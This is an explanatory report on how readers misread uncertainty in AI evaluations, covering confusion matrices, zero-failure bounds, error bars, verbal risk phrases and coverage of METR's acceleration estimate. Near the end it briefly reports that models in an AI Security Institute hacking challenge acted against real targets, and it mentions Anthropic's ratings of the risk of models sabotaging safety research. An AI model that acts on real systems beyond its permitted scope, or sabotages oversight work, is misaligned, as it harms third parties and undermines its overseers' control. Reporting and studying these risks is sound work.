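Several results in Fenwick and colleagues' review favour the critics. Sirota and colleagues found no detectable difference when they varied how realistic the icons in a diagram were, although realism might be expected to help if the mind is adapted to counting real objects. The diagrams helped only when they clarified relations between groups that the text had left unclear. In another study, advanced medical students solved 70% to 73% of problems with diagrams labelled in probabilities and 80% with the same diagrams labelled in counts. The diagrams already contained the necessary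 figures, so the students had to choose the right one instead of calculating it. For questions about two things being true together, such as having cancer and testing positive, probabilities led to more correct answers than counts in three of five layouts.

Chapman and Liu add that an evolved preference for counts should appear across the whole species, not mainly in more numerate people. People might share the preference and still differ in whether they can finish the calculation, which weakens this argument. Defenders of ecological rationality also reply that critics have confused natural frequencies with other kinds of count, and that the 1995 account already included the shorter arithmetic and the nested groups. This leaves less disagreement than two decades of argument suggest, and most of it is about the evolutionary explanation. Fenwick and colleagues propose studying how people learn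 a range of methods instead, because people with mathematical training can often solve the problems in any format.

The nested sets view is more useful for AI evaluations because it implies that a diagram showing what each percentage is a share of might work nearly as well as raw counts, at least for trained readers. A developer that cannot publish raw counts for security reasons could use such a diagram instead.

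### Confusion matrices

Machine-learning specialists usually present a classifier's errors in a confusion matrix, a grid that compares the classifier's labels with the correct ones. The table of a million requests above is a confusion matrix, though a specialist would label its four inner cells "true positive" (99), "false positive" (9,999), "false negative" (1) and "true negative" (989,901). The numbers are natural frequencies, so in principle the grid should be easy to use.

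*Designing Alternative Representations of Confusion Matrices to Support Non-Expert Public Understanding* (Shen, Jin and colleagues, 2020) tested how well the public understands confusion matrices. Its example was an algorithm that US courts have used to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. In a survey of 102 people, 98% had trouble with the terms. Some could not tell whether "positive" referred to the algorithm's label or to what the defendant did. About 54% were confused about which direction to read the matrix in, and 45% mixed up categories with their subcategories, for instance by taking "positive" to mean "true positive".

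The researchers then designed four alternatives. One kept the grid but replaced the technical terms with phrases such as "labeled high risk" and "reoffended". The others used the same plain labels in a tree diagram, a flow chart or a bar chart. The researchers randomly assigned 483 people recruited online to one of the five versions and asked each person 11 questions.

| Version | Average correct answers, of 11 |
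|---|---|
| Standard grid with technical terms | 6.7 |
| Grid with plain labels | 8.2 |
| Tree diagram with plain labels | 8.2 |
| Bar chart with plain labels | 8.6 |
| Flow chart with plain labels | 8.9 |

Changing the labels produced most of the improvement. It also raised people's agreement that the information was easy to understand from 2.9 to 5.1 on a seven-point scale. Of the three diagrams, only the flow chart did significantly better overall than the relabelled grid, but people didn't rate it as easier to understand. Shen and colleagues suspect this was because it was unfamiliar. An evaluator who asked readers which version they preferred could easily discard the one they understood best.

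The questions were simpler than most Bayesian problems. Four only required finding a number in the display, which partly explains the high scores. The two most relevant questions here asked what share of people who did not reoffend had a high-risk label (the false positive rate) and what share of people with a high-risk label did not reoffend (100% minus the positive predictive value). Shen and colleagues scored these together with two easier comparisons, and the plain labels did not significantly improve scores on that group of four. The flow chart did, perhaps because its arrows run from the algorithm's label to the outcome, the same direction as the positive predictive value. Relabelling the grid is probably worthwhile in any evaluation report, but clear labels alone may not stop readers from swapping the two rates. Reoffending is far more common than dangerous requests to an AI model,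 so the experiment did not test readers on a rare event.

### Advice from an AI with unbalanced training data

If a rare disease makes up most of an AI model's training examples, the model learns the wrong base rate and will tend to diagnose the disease too often. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens when people who may neglect base rates take advice from such a model.

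The study's 46 participants in the UK judged whether fictitious patients had a common cold, influenza or dengue fever, a tropical disease that the instructions described as very rare in Europe. They made a diagnosis, saw the AI's advice and could then change their diagnosis. Each did this 60 times with a model trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease and 60 times with one trained mostly on dengue. The researchers chose the cases so that each model was right exactly half the time.

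When participants were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the correct answer 55% of the time with the balanced model but only 12% with the unbalanced one. People seem to have noticed that the unbalanced model repeatedly predicted dengue and stopped following its advice, even when it was correct. Yet they also picked up some of its bias, becoming more likely over the trials to choose dengue before they saw the advice. With the balanced model, participants became less likely to do so.

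Von Felten and colleagues conclude that the two biases reinforce each other, but they changed the analysis behind this conclusion after registering their plan, so it is exploratory. They also found little neglect of dengue's rarity at the outset, because participants chose dengue less often than the common cold. That standard seems lenient, since participants still chose dengue about 63 times for every 100 times they chose a cold, although the instructions mentioned only six locally acquired cases in Europe.

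The experiment tested how people use an AI's advice rather than how they read its error rates, and the researchers kept their numeracy measurements for a possible follow-up. The models' accuracy figures are more relevant to evaluation reports. The model trained on unbalanced data was 95% accurate on that data and 73% accurate on a balanced test set, while the other model was about 82% accurate in both training and testing. A buyer who compared only the training figures would have picked the model that did worse on the balanced test set.

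### What zero failures can show

The rarest events often do not appear in a test. If a developer runs an AI assistant through 300 ordinary office tasks and it never deletes a file by mistake, the observed failure rate is 0%, but the true rate could be above zero.

To see how high the true rate could plausibly be, call it *p*. The chance of no failures in 300 independent trials is (1 − *p*)^300. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

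(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

The rule of three states that after *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. The exact bound is the value of *p* that solves (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. The rule approximates it because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small *p*, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*.

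| Trials without a failure | Approximate 95% upper bound | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 100,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

The last column gives upper bounds, not forecasts. The assistant's true failure rate may be much lower, but 300 trials without a failure are too few to rule out 10,000 failures in a million uses. To support a claim of less than one failure per million uses, a developer would need about three million trials without a failure.

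The size of the danger also depends on what the trials were. If the 300 trials had been attempts to extract dangerous help, the 1% bound would apply to such attempts and not to all uses. If 1 request in 10,000 were such an attempt, a million requests would contain 100 of them, and at a 1% failure rate one would succeed. A reader who multiplied 1% by a million would overestimate the number of successes by a factor of 10,000.

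A result of zero failures can also make a weak test look better than a strong one. If a model has no failures in 30 trials, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 10%. For a model with 2 failures in 3,000 trials, the upper bound is about 0.2%. A summary table would show 0% for the first model and 0.07% for the second, although the evidence for the second model's safety is much stronger.

None of the experiments above asked people to judge a failure rate from tests that found no failures, so they don't show whether lay readers take such a result as proof of safety, as fuzzy-trace theory suggests they might. Readers who do are exaggerating the difference between no failures and one, because a single failure in 300 trials would raise the upper bound on the failure rate only from about 1% to about 1.6%.

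The rule of three also assumes that the trials resemble real use and that one failure does not make another more likely. Attackers break the first assumption by looking for requests that the testers did not try. Three hundred refusals of known attacks are therefore very weak evidence of the failure rate against a new one, and repeating the same attacks three million times would not make that evidence stronger.

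## Intervals and error bars

A test with no failures needs only an upper limit on the failure rate, but most evaluations record both successes and failures and need both a lower and an upper limit. Charts usually show this range as an error bar, a line extending above and below the score. Readers often use these bars to decide whether one model is better than another, but that takes a further calculation, and the bars alone may not contain enough information for it.

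### Computing an interval for a score and for a difference

Suppose Model A answers 160 of 200 benchmark questions correctly (80%) and Model B answers 170 (85%). The standard error measures how much a score typically varies from one sample of questions to the next. For a score *p* on *n* questions, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction:

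Model A: 80% ± 1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 / 200) = 80% ± 5.5 points

Model B: 85% ± 1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 200) = 85% ± 4.9 points

If the models answered separate samples of questions, the margin for the difference combines both standard errors:

1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 / 200 + 0.85 × 0.15 / 200) ≈ 7.4 points

B leads by 5 points with a margin of error of 7.4 points, so the interval for its true lead runs from −2.4 to 12.4 points. Because the interval includes zero, a buyer cannot rule out that A is the better model. Each model would have to answer about 440 questions for a 5-point lead to exceed its margin of error.

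The margin of error for the difference between two scores is smaller than the sum of the two scores' margins, so their error bars can overlap even when the difference is statistically significant. If model A scored 80% and model B scored 85% on 500 questions each, A's interval would run from 76.5% to 83.5% and B's from 81.9% to 88.1%. These intervals overlap, but the interval for B's lead is 0.3 to 9.7 points, which excludes zero.

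Evaluators usually give both models the same questions, and this allows a sharper comparison. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, do nothing to separate them. If only B was right on *b* questions and only A was right on *c*, the margin is:

1.96 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n*

The table shows three ways the same two scores could arise from 200 shared questions. The correlation measures how strongly the models tend to succeed on the same questions, with 0 meaning no relation.

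| Only B right | Only A right | Correlation | Margin | Interval for B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 24 | 0 | 7.4 points | −2.4 to 12.4 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.5 | 5.3 points | −0.3 to 10.3 |
| 14 | 4 | 0.7 | 4.1 points | 0.9 to 9.1 |

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reported correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between leading models on popular benchmarks. Comparing models question by question should therefore usually narrow the margin of error, though not always enough to establish which model is ahead. Readers who have only the two scores and their error bars cannot do this calculation, because it requires *b* and *c*, so the evaluator has to publish the interval for the difference.

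### One score, two intervals

The calculations above treat the 200 questions as a sample from a larger supply, but sometimes people only want to know how well a model does on those 200. In February 2026, the US standards institute NIST issued *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3). The paper distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the potential questions similar to those in the set.

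Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy need different intervals. Suppose, as an extreme case, that Model A gets the same 160 questions right and the same 40 wrong every time it takes the test. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%, with no margin of error. Its generalized accuracy still has a margin of 5.5 points, because a different 200 questions might have been easier or harder for it, and repeating the test does not reduce this margin. If the model instead had an 80% chance of success on every question, running the test ten times would shrink both margins to about 1.8 points.

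Real models fall between these extremes, and two tests with the same average score can fall at different points between them. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, gives an example from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. A group of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables of data and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. On the table problems, the models were more consistent when answering the same question again, but their performance varied more from one question to another. Extra runs would therefore reduce the uncertainty less on the table problems, because more of it comes from the choice of questions.

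Keller and colleagues analysed results from 22 leading models on three benchmarks. The usual formula, used for Models A and B above, gave valid intervals for generalized accuracy but unnecessarily wide ones for benchmark accuracy. According to NIST, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy on a set of hard science questions. A developer could then correctly say that its model beat a rival's on the test, but a buyer would have no good evidence that it would do better on similar questions.

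The researchers also tried a more elaborate statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty and each AI model's ability. It narrowed the intervals for generalized accuracy further but required more assumptions. This is awkward for lay readers, because three intervals of different widths can all be defensible for the same score. The narrowest may only reflect an easier question, but readers could mistake it for the best measurement. NIST's main advice is for evaluators to define which accuracy they mean, and a director can reasonably ask them for a one-sentence definition.

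Neither interval accounts for every possible source of error in a figure. For example, ErnestScribbler found that the published intervals for METR's time horizons widen by 14% when they include the uncertainty in the human task times.

### What trained researchers get wrong

In *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals* (2014), Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues tested 120 psychology researchers, 34 master's students and 442 first-year students in the Netherlands. Participants read that a fictitious professor had run an experiment and reported a 95% confidence interval of 0.1 to 0.4 for the mean. They then marked six statements about the interval as true or false. All six were false, a possibility mentioned in the instructions.

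On average, the researchers accepted 3.45 of the six false statements, and the first-year students, who had never studied statistical inference, accepted 3.51. Only 3% of the researchers rejected all six, and those who claimed more experience with statistics did no better than the rest.

The best-known of the six statements, which 59% of the researchers accepted, is that there is a 95% probability that the true mean lies between 0.1 and 0.4. In the standard theory, however, the 95% describes the method, not any single range it produces. In *Interpreting confidence intervals*, Jeff Miller and Rolf Ulrich (2016) objected that the survey did not justify such a harsh verdict on researchers, and they disputed its account of the correct interpretations.

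This error probably does little harm to someone acting on an AI evaluation. If a model completes 120 of 200 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is about 53% to 67%. A Bayesian calculation, which does give the probability that the true rate lies in a range, produces nearly the same interval when nothing else is known about the model. The error matters more when there is strong outside evidence. If ten earlier tests had put the success rate near 40%, it would be a mistake to feel 95% sure that the rate was above 53%.

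A related mistake is to expect 95% of repeat tests to land inside the first test's 95% interval. Cumming, Williams and Fidler (2004), in *Replication and researchers' understanding of confidence intervals and standard error bars*, found this belief was common among 263 researchers who had published journal articles. The true average is about 83%, because the second test has its own sampling error. An official who sees a repeat evaluation land just outside the first interval might suspect that the model has changed, but roughly one repeat in six would land outside it by chance.

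Comparing error bars causes more practical trouble. For *Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars*, Belia, Fidler and colleagues (2005) invited authors from psychology, behavioural neuroscience and medicine to a website that displayed two averages with error bars. The 473 who responded moved one average up or down until they judged the two to be just significantly different, meaning that a gap at least that large would arise only 5% of the time if the true averages were equal. Some saw 95% confidence intervals, and others saw bars of one standard error, which are about half as long.

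Many respondents did not adequately distinguish 95% confidence intervals from standard error bars. The distinction matters when readers treat two averages as significantly different because their bars don't touch. For two separate groups of equal precision, 95% intervals that just touch correspond to a p-value of about 0.006, so this rule is much stricter than the usual 0.05 threshold. Standard error bars that just touch correspond to a p-value of about 0.16, which makes the rule much too lax. Many respondents also failed to appreciate that the rule changes when the same people provide both averages, as in a before-and-after study. The same problem arises when two AI models answer the same questions.

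The impression a chart gives can depend on which error bars the developer draws. With standard error bars, Model A's range is 77.2% to 82.8% and Model B's is 82.5% to 87.5%. These bars overlap by only 0.3 points, so a reader who applied the touching rule would come close to concluding that B is better. With 95% intervals, the bars for the same data overlap by more than five points.

Readers can also make the opposite mistake of treating an interval that includes zero as proof of no effect. METR (2026) estimated how AI tools changed the time software developers needed for their tasks. Tasks took an estimated 18% less time for developers who had also taken part in an earlier study (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for new recruits (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero but are also compatible with a substantial saving. METR concluded that the tools probably did speed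 developers up, and that the true effect could be much larger among the developers and tasks missing from the experiment, which the intervals do not account for.

### The height of a band and its width

People who use forecasts at work may have no training in statistics, and they can have trouble understanding even the chart itself. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) tested 16 hospital staff, including 12 ward managers or their assistants and four registered nurses. The participants used a prototype that forecast how much care patients would need and how many staff would be absent over the next 30 days.

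One version showed each forecast as a single line. A second added a shaded 95% prediction band, the range in which the actual value should fall 95% of the time. A button opened a short explanation, which said among other things that a wider band means a more uncertain forecast. The third version also compared the previous month's forecasts with what had happened. The table gives the average scores on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed days and wrongly chosen ones.

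| Question | Line only | With band | With band and past results |
|---|---|---|---|
| On which days is action required? | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| On which days is care demand lowest? | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| On which days are absences highest? | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| On which days is the demand forecast least uncertain? | – | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| On which days is the absence forecast most uncertain? | – | 0.31 | 0.50 |

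The staff read the forecasts fairly well but read the uncertainty badly. When asked which day was most uncertain, they often picked the day when the band reached its highest point instead of the day when it was widest, even after reading the explanation. When asked which day was least uncertain, they tended to look for the lowest point.

Past results had no consistent benefit. With them, people found more of the days when the absence forecast was most uncertain, but their score for the demand forecast fell, possibly by chance. The exact scores mean little because there were only 16 participants and the researchers drew the bands by hand to suit the questions. Rollwagen and colleagues also acknowledge that people in some earlier studies understood prediction bands without any explanation. But the type of error is plausible, because a similar one occurs in weather forecasting. In *The Advantages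 of Predictive Interval Forecasts for Non-Expert Users and the Impact of Visualizations*, Savelli and Joslyn (2013) showed people a bracket around the forecast temperature, and some took its ends to be the day's high and low.

Readers could make a similar mistake with METR's time-horizon chart. Some of the most capable models have the longest error bars, which also reach the highest points on the chart, and a reader could take the top of a bar as something the model achieved. METR's Joel Becker told Coast FM that the staff were "increasingly nervous" about their measurements because the range for Claude Opus 4.6 was so large.

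The hospital staff were also less confident in their decisions when they saw the band, rating their confidence at 3.9 out of 7, compared with 5.0 with the plain line. Lower confidence might be appropriate when a forecast is uncertain, but the staff had mostly misread which days were uncertain, and their confidence was not reliably related to how well they had answered. Some who understood the band did not know how to use it. One planner's good answer was to arrange spare staff for days when absences were hard to predict.

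### Dots and moving bars

Researchers in data visualisation have tried to replace error bands with things people can count. In a quantile dotplot, the designer divides the range of possible outcomes into equally likely parts and draws one dot for each. A 20-dot plot of Model B's lead over Model A, when each answered a separate set of 200 questions, would have 18 dots on the side where B is better and two on the side where A is better. A reader can see that B is probably better, at odds of about 9 to 1, without knowing what a standard error is.

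Drawing those dots means treating the interval as a set of probabilities for the true lead, the reading that Hoekstra and colleagues marked as false. An evaluator who wants to use dots should do a Bayesian calculation first. For simple scores like these, with no strong prior evidence, the calculation would hardly change the dots.

Most of the evidence on quantile dotplots comes from bus arrival times. *When (ish) is My Bus?* (Kay, Kola and colleagues, 2016) compared them with smooth curves of the same probabilities and found a modest gain: people's estimates varied about 1.15 times less with the dots. *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (Fernandes, Walls and colleagues, 2018) tested decisions by paying people according to how well they chose when to leave for the bus. People who saw 50 dots earned 97% of what a perfect decision-maker could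 expect, 5 percentage points more than people who saw only a predicted time. The dots also made people's choices more consistent. Written statements of uncertainty did worse than the dots, and how well they worked depended on which probability they mentioned.

The 5 points in that experiment are a gain over having no uncertainty information, not over error bars. Participants also made the same kind of choice many times and learned the outcomes, whereas a board rarely makes the same release decision twice.

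A hypothetical outcome plot is an animated alternative to error bars that shows one possible result after another, a fraction of a second apart. In an animation of Models A and B, the two bars would move up and down, and B's would be higher in about nine frames out of ten. Hullman, Resnick and Adar (2015), in *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots for Inferences about Reliability of Variable Ordering*, found that people judged how reliably one quantity exceeded another much more accurately with the animation than with error bars or violin plots. For most questions about a single quantity, the animation and the static displays did about equally well. The animation therefore helps mainly with comparisons, where error bars are weakest. However, it can't appear in a printed board paper, and it would have to sample A's and B's results jointly because the models answered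 the same questions.

Another experiment suggests that the choice of interval can matter as much as the design. In *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects in Scientific Results*, Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020) showed some people confidence intervals for the average result of a treatment and others prediction intervals for individual results. The first group overestimated the benefit and offered to pay more for the treatment. A confidence interval shrinks as the sample grows, but individual results remain just as varied. A manager who sees that an AI tool saves 20 minutes per task on average, with a narrow confidence interval, may likewise not realise that it wastes time on many tasks.

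There may be no single best display. In *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions*, Kale, Kay and Hullman (2021) compared eight designs, including intervals, dots and animations. The designs that gave people the least biased sense of an effect's size did not lead to the best decisions.

### Do ranges cost trust?

Some officials and developers worry that giving a range will make them look incompetent. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, which reports five experiments with 5,780 people. Participants read figures on subjects such as unemployment and migration, with or without a statement of uncertainty. One experiment took place on the BBC News website, with the site's readers as participants.

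Participants noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly. Most of that fall came from verbal statements, such as a warning that the true figure could be higher or lower. Numeric ranges reduced trust little or not at all. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) again found that numeric ranges had little or no effect.

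Some later evidence is less reassuring. *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science* (Kreps and Kriner, 2020) surveyed more than 6,000 Americans about COVID-19 projections and found that emphasising uncertainty could erode trust in some contexts. Playing it down raised support in the short term, but later reversals could weaken that gain or even reduce trust in science. *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health information about COVID-19* (Schneider, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) found that people trusted a claim less after reading that the evidence for it was of low quality. People who read nothing about quality responded much like those who read that it was high.

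That last loss of trust seems appropriate, since weak evidence deserves less trust. An evaluator who omits the quality of the evidence may make a result seem more credible than it is. Stating uncertainty can also preserve trust when a forecast turns out wrong. In *Uncertainty forecasts improve weather-related decisions and attenuate the effects of forecast error* (Joslyn and LeClerc, 2012), participants decided whether to treat roads against ice. Those who saw the probability of freezing made better decisions and trusted the forecast more than those who saw only a predicted temperature.

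Readers may judge AI developers more harshly than they would a statistics office, because they have more reason to suspect the developers' motives. But on present evidence, fear of losing trust is a weak reason to leave out a numeric range.

### How a range fared in the press

In November 2026, a range from an AI evaluation received wide coverage. METR had spent eleven weeks examining how fast Anthropic was improving its models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on an index that combines many benchmark scores. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

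METR also gave an overall judgement based on the index, interviews and internal data. It put the speed-up on well-specified tasks at around twice the earlier rate and added that it "would not be surprised" if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR gave no probability for this second range, which is rightly wider than the confidence interval because it allows for more sources of error.

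ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) and Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) are the same Associated Press story, which has "around twice" in its first sentence. The ETV Bharat version mentions METR's many caveats, including the limit to well-specified tasks, but gives neither range. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* prints the full confidence interval, but under the label "Pace of progress has doubled", which is what a hurried reader would remember.

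The judgement range changed more when others reported it. The newsletter thezvi quotes METR's wording but labels the range "CI", for confidence interval, in its own summary. Rodriguez tells listeners in the podcast script *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the speed-up "could be anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times". The Argentine news site Infobae gives both ranges and describes the wider one similarly. Readers of these accounts could take the two ends of the range for firm limits, although METR had offered them as values that would not surprise it.

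The French writer Thomas handles the figure more carefully in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*. He keeps the interval, warns that choices of method move the estimate even further, and advises readers to ask what has doubled. He uses invented scores to explain that an index rising by 15 points a year and then by 30 has doubled its pace. This does not mean that each team works twice as fast or that the next model will arrive in half the time.

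The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 holds only if METR's way of analysing the scores is right. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other analysis choices, and was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Rodriguez describes an objection from the philosopher Toby Ord, who attributes part of the rise to a single model with a much larger training run. Allowing for that jump also gives 1.4, which is below the confidence interval. But according to Rodriguez, almost all of METR's own variations still came out at around twice as fast. METR also had other evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of it, so outsiders cannot check how much it should count against the lower figure.

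The small difference between 1.9 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that crossing it requires the company to observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to its research, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Someone who takes "1.9" literally would disagree, while someone who reads "doubled" would agree. The interval includes 2, so the benchmark scores alone cannot show whether Anthropic has crossed it.

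Anthropic stated in its August risk report that progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2. According to Rodriguez, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private figures. The statement was correct, but 1.97 is so close to 2 that readers needed the number and its interval to judge how reassuring the statement was. Anthropic has since declared in a filing for its share offering that it has crossed the threshold, based on its current pace and what it expects from its next models.

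## Risk ratings in words and coloured grids

Anthropic had a number for how fast its models were improving, but its overall ratings of catastrophic risk are in words, such as "very low but not negligible". Climate scientists, intelligence analysts and doctors also often describe probabilities in words. A reader can repeat such a phrase exactly and still have a very different probability in mind from the writer.

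### Why assessors use words

People overwhelmingly prefer to express uncertainty in words, according to *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016). Words seem more natural, and an exact figure can suggest more precision than the evidence supports. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) describes the same preference among doctors and intelligence agencies, and a fear that numbers would give an "illusion of rigor".

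Many organisations keep the words but publish a list that gives each approved phrase a numerical range. The table compares parts of two such lists, one from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, and one from the US intelligence community.

| Phrase | IPCC | US intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 5–20% |
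| Unlikely | Below 33% | 20–45% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Above 90% | 80–95% |

An intelligence analyst would call an event with a 15% chance "very unlikely", while a climate scientist using the IPCC's scale could only call it "unlikely". The IPCC's ranges also overlap, so an event with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely".

### What readers take the words to mean

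In a 2014 study, Budescu and his colleagues tested how the public interprets the IPCC's probability phrases. They collected almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages, from 25 samples in 24 countries. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability that the IPCC meant in each. In every sample, the estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended.

Some participants saw the sentences as the IPCC prints them and could consult its table of definitions. Others always saw the range next to the phrase, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". The second group's estimates matched the definitions more often, and the group distinguished better between the phrases. Speakers of different languages also interpreted each phrase more similarly when they saw the range, which would help officials who read a risk report in translation.

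Budescu thinks the definitions are partly to blame, because the IPCC's ranges for "very likely" and "very unlikely" are narrower and more extreme than what most people mean by those words. His team used the US participants' answers to set new boundaries, then tested them on the British and Australian answers. About 40% of estimates fell within the new ranges, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. Most estimates were still outside the new ranges, so better definitions alone will not solve the problem.

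Wintle and colleagues ran a similar experiment with the intelligence list. They showed 924 members of the public eight statements from US intelligence reports and asked for the lowest, highest and best estimate of the probability the authors meant. They then measured how far each person's range overlapped with the official one. For someone who read "very unlikely" as 1–15%, when the official range is 5–20%, the calculation is:

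Overlap = (15 − 5) / (20 − 1) = 10/19 ≈ 53%

The top line is the part the two ranges share, and the bottom line is the whole stretch they cover together. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four formats.

| Format | Average overlap | Best estimates within the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Link to a table of definitions | 39% | 64% |
| Definition appears when the mouse is over the phrase | 40% | 65% |
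| Range in brackets after the phrase | 66% | 82% |

Only the brackets made a large difference. Fewer than half of the people with a link clicked on it, and those who did typically looked up two of the eight phrases. A developer that defines "very low" in an appendix should therefore expect most readers to miss the definition. Some readers also seem to treat a definition as optional, because 18% of best estimates in the brackets group fell outside the range shown on the screen.

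Wintle and colleagues found that more numerate people kept closer to the official ranges, but the correlation was only 0.25, and education had no significant effect. Their participants had already signed up to hear about a research project, so they were probably more interested in such questions than the average citizen.

The two experiments gave different results for the milder phrases. The intelligence readers put "unlikely" at 29% on average and "likely" at 73%, both further from 50% than the middle of the official ranges. An earlier study by Budescu's team, using IPCC sentences, found 44% and 54%. The difference may come from the subject matter or from the IPCC's confusing ranges. But at the extreme ends of the scale, both groups' estimates shifted towards 50%. Ratings of AI catastrophes are nearly all at the low end, so lay readers probably take "very low" to mean a higher probability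 than the developer does.

People also disagreed more about negative phrases. Their best estimates for "unlikely" had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 21 percentage points, compared with 13 for "likely". Negative phrases draw attention to the event not happening, which can change decisions even when people assign the same number. Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment in which almost three times as many people endorsed a treatment with "some possibility" of working as one whose effectiveness was "quite uncertain", although a control group had given both phrases the same probability. In "very low but not negligible", the first half draws attention to the event not happening and the second half to it happening, so two directors could form opposite impressions depending on which half they remember.

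### Severity and base rates

The meaning of a phrase also depends on the event it describes. Readers tend to assign it a higher number when they think the event is common, so a "good chance" of snow suggests a higher probability in January than in October. They also tend to do so when the outcome is more severe, even after researchers control for how common it seems. According to Wintle and colleagues, even weather forecasters who have learned to link particular numbers with particular phrases still vary in how they interpret those phrases when the context changes.

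With an AI catastrophe, the two influences work against each other. A minister who thinks mainly about the millions of possible deaths may read "unlikely" as 20%, while a colleague who thinks mainly about the lack of any precedent may read it as one in a million. Nobody seems to have measured which influence is stronger for AI, and it could well differ from reader to reader.

### Anthropic's ratings

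Anthropic has repeatedly rated the risk that its models might act on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe, for instance by corrupting safety research. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) made the first assessment in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for later obligations. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* covered Claude Opus 4.6, and the company then assessed Claude Mythos Preview and its summer 2026 models.

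| Date | Models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models in use in summer 2025 | "Very low, but not fully negligible" |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | "Very low but not negligible" |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | "Very low", but higher than for earlier models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and an internal "Model 2" | "Low" |

The overview of the Opus 4.6 report gives no probability for its rating. Neither does the executive summary of the broader *Risk Report* that Anthropic published the same month. The company explains likelihood through examples instead. It would consider this kind of harm "very unlikely" if models could not reliably do complex technical work and people reviewed it closely, and "highly plausible" if models routinely did such work with very little oversight. It is more specific about severity and gives a number, using a 50% proportional increase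 in the likelihood of a global catastrophe as an example.

The meaning of "low" is also unclear within the February report. The summary rates sabotage and the production of known chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", automated research as "very low", and novel weapons as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". It then concludes that all four risks are "low". A reader could reasonably infer that "very low" is part of "low", as "very likely" is part of "likely" on the IPCC's list.

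In August, Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a security blog, describes the main one. The UK's AI Security Institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times on several models with internet access, and in ten runs the models took action against real targets. Mythos 5, tested without its normal safeguards, took 17 of the 19 actions. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts.

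The Axios headline says that Anthropic sees risks "rising", but Anthropic said it had become less certain. *Anthropic Risk Report*, in the newsletter thezvi, quotes the company's reasoning that the detailed arguments still supported "very low", but that it chose "low" out of caution because of this uncertainty. In a later document on new models, Anthropic again referred to "increased uncertainty in light of recent incident disclosures".

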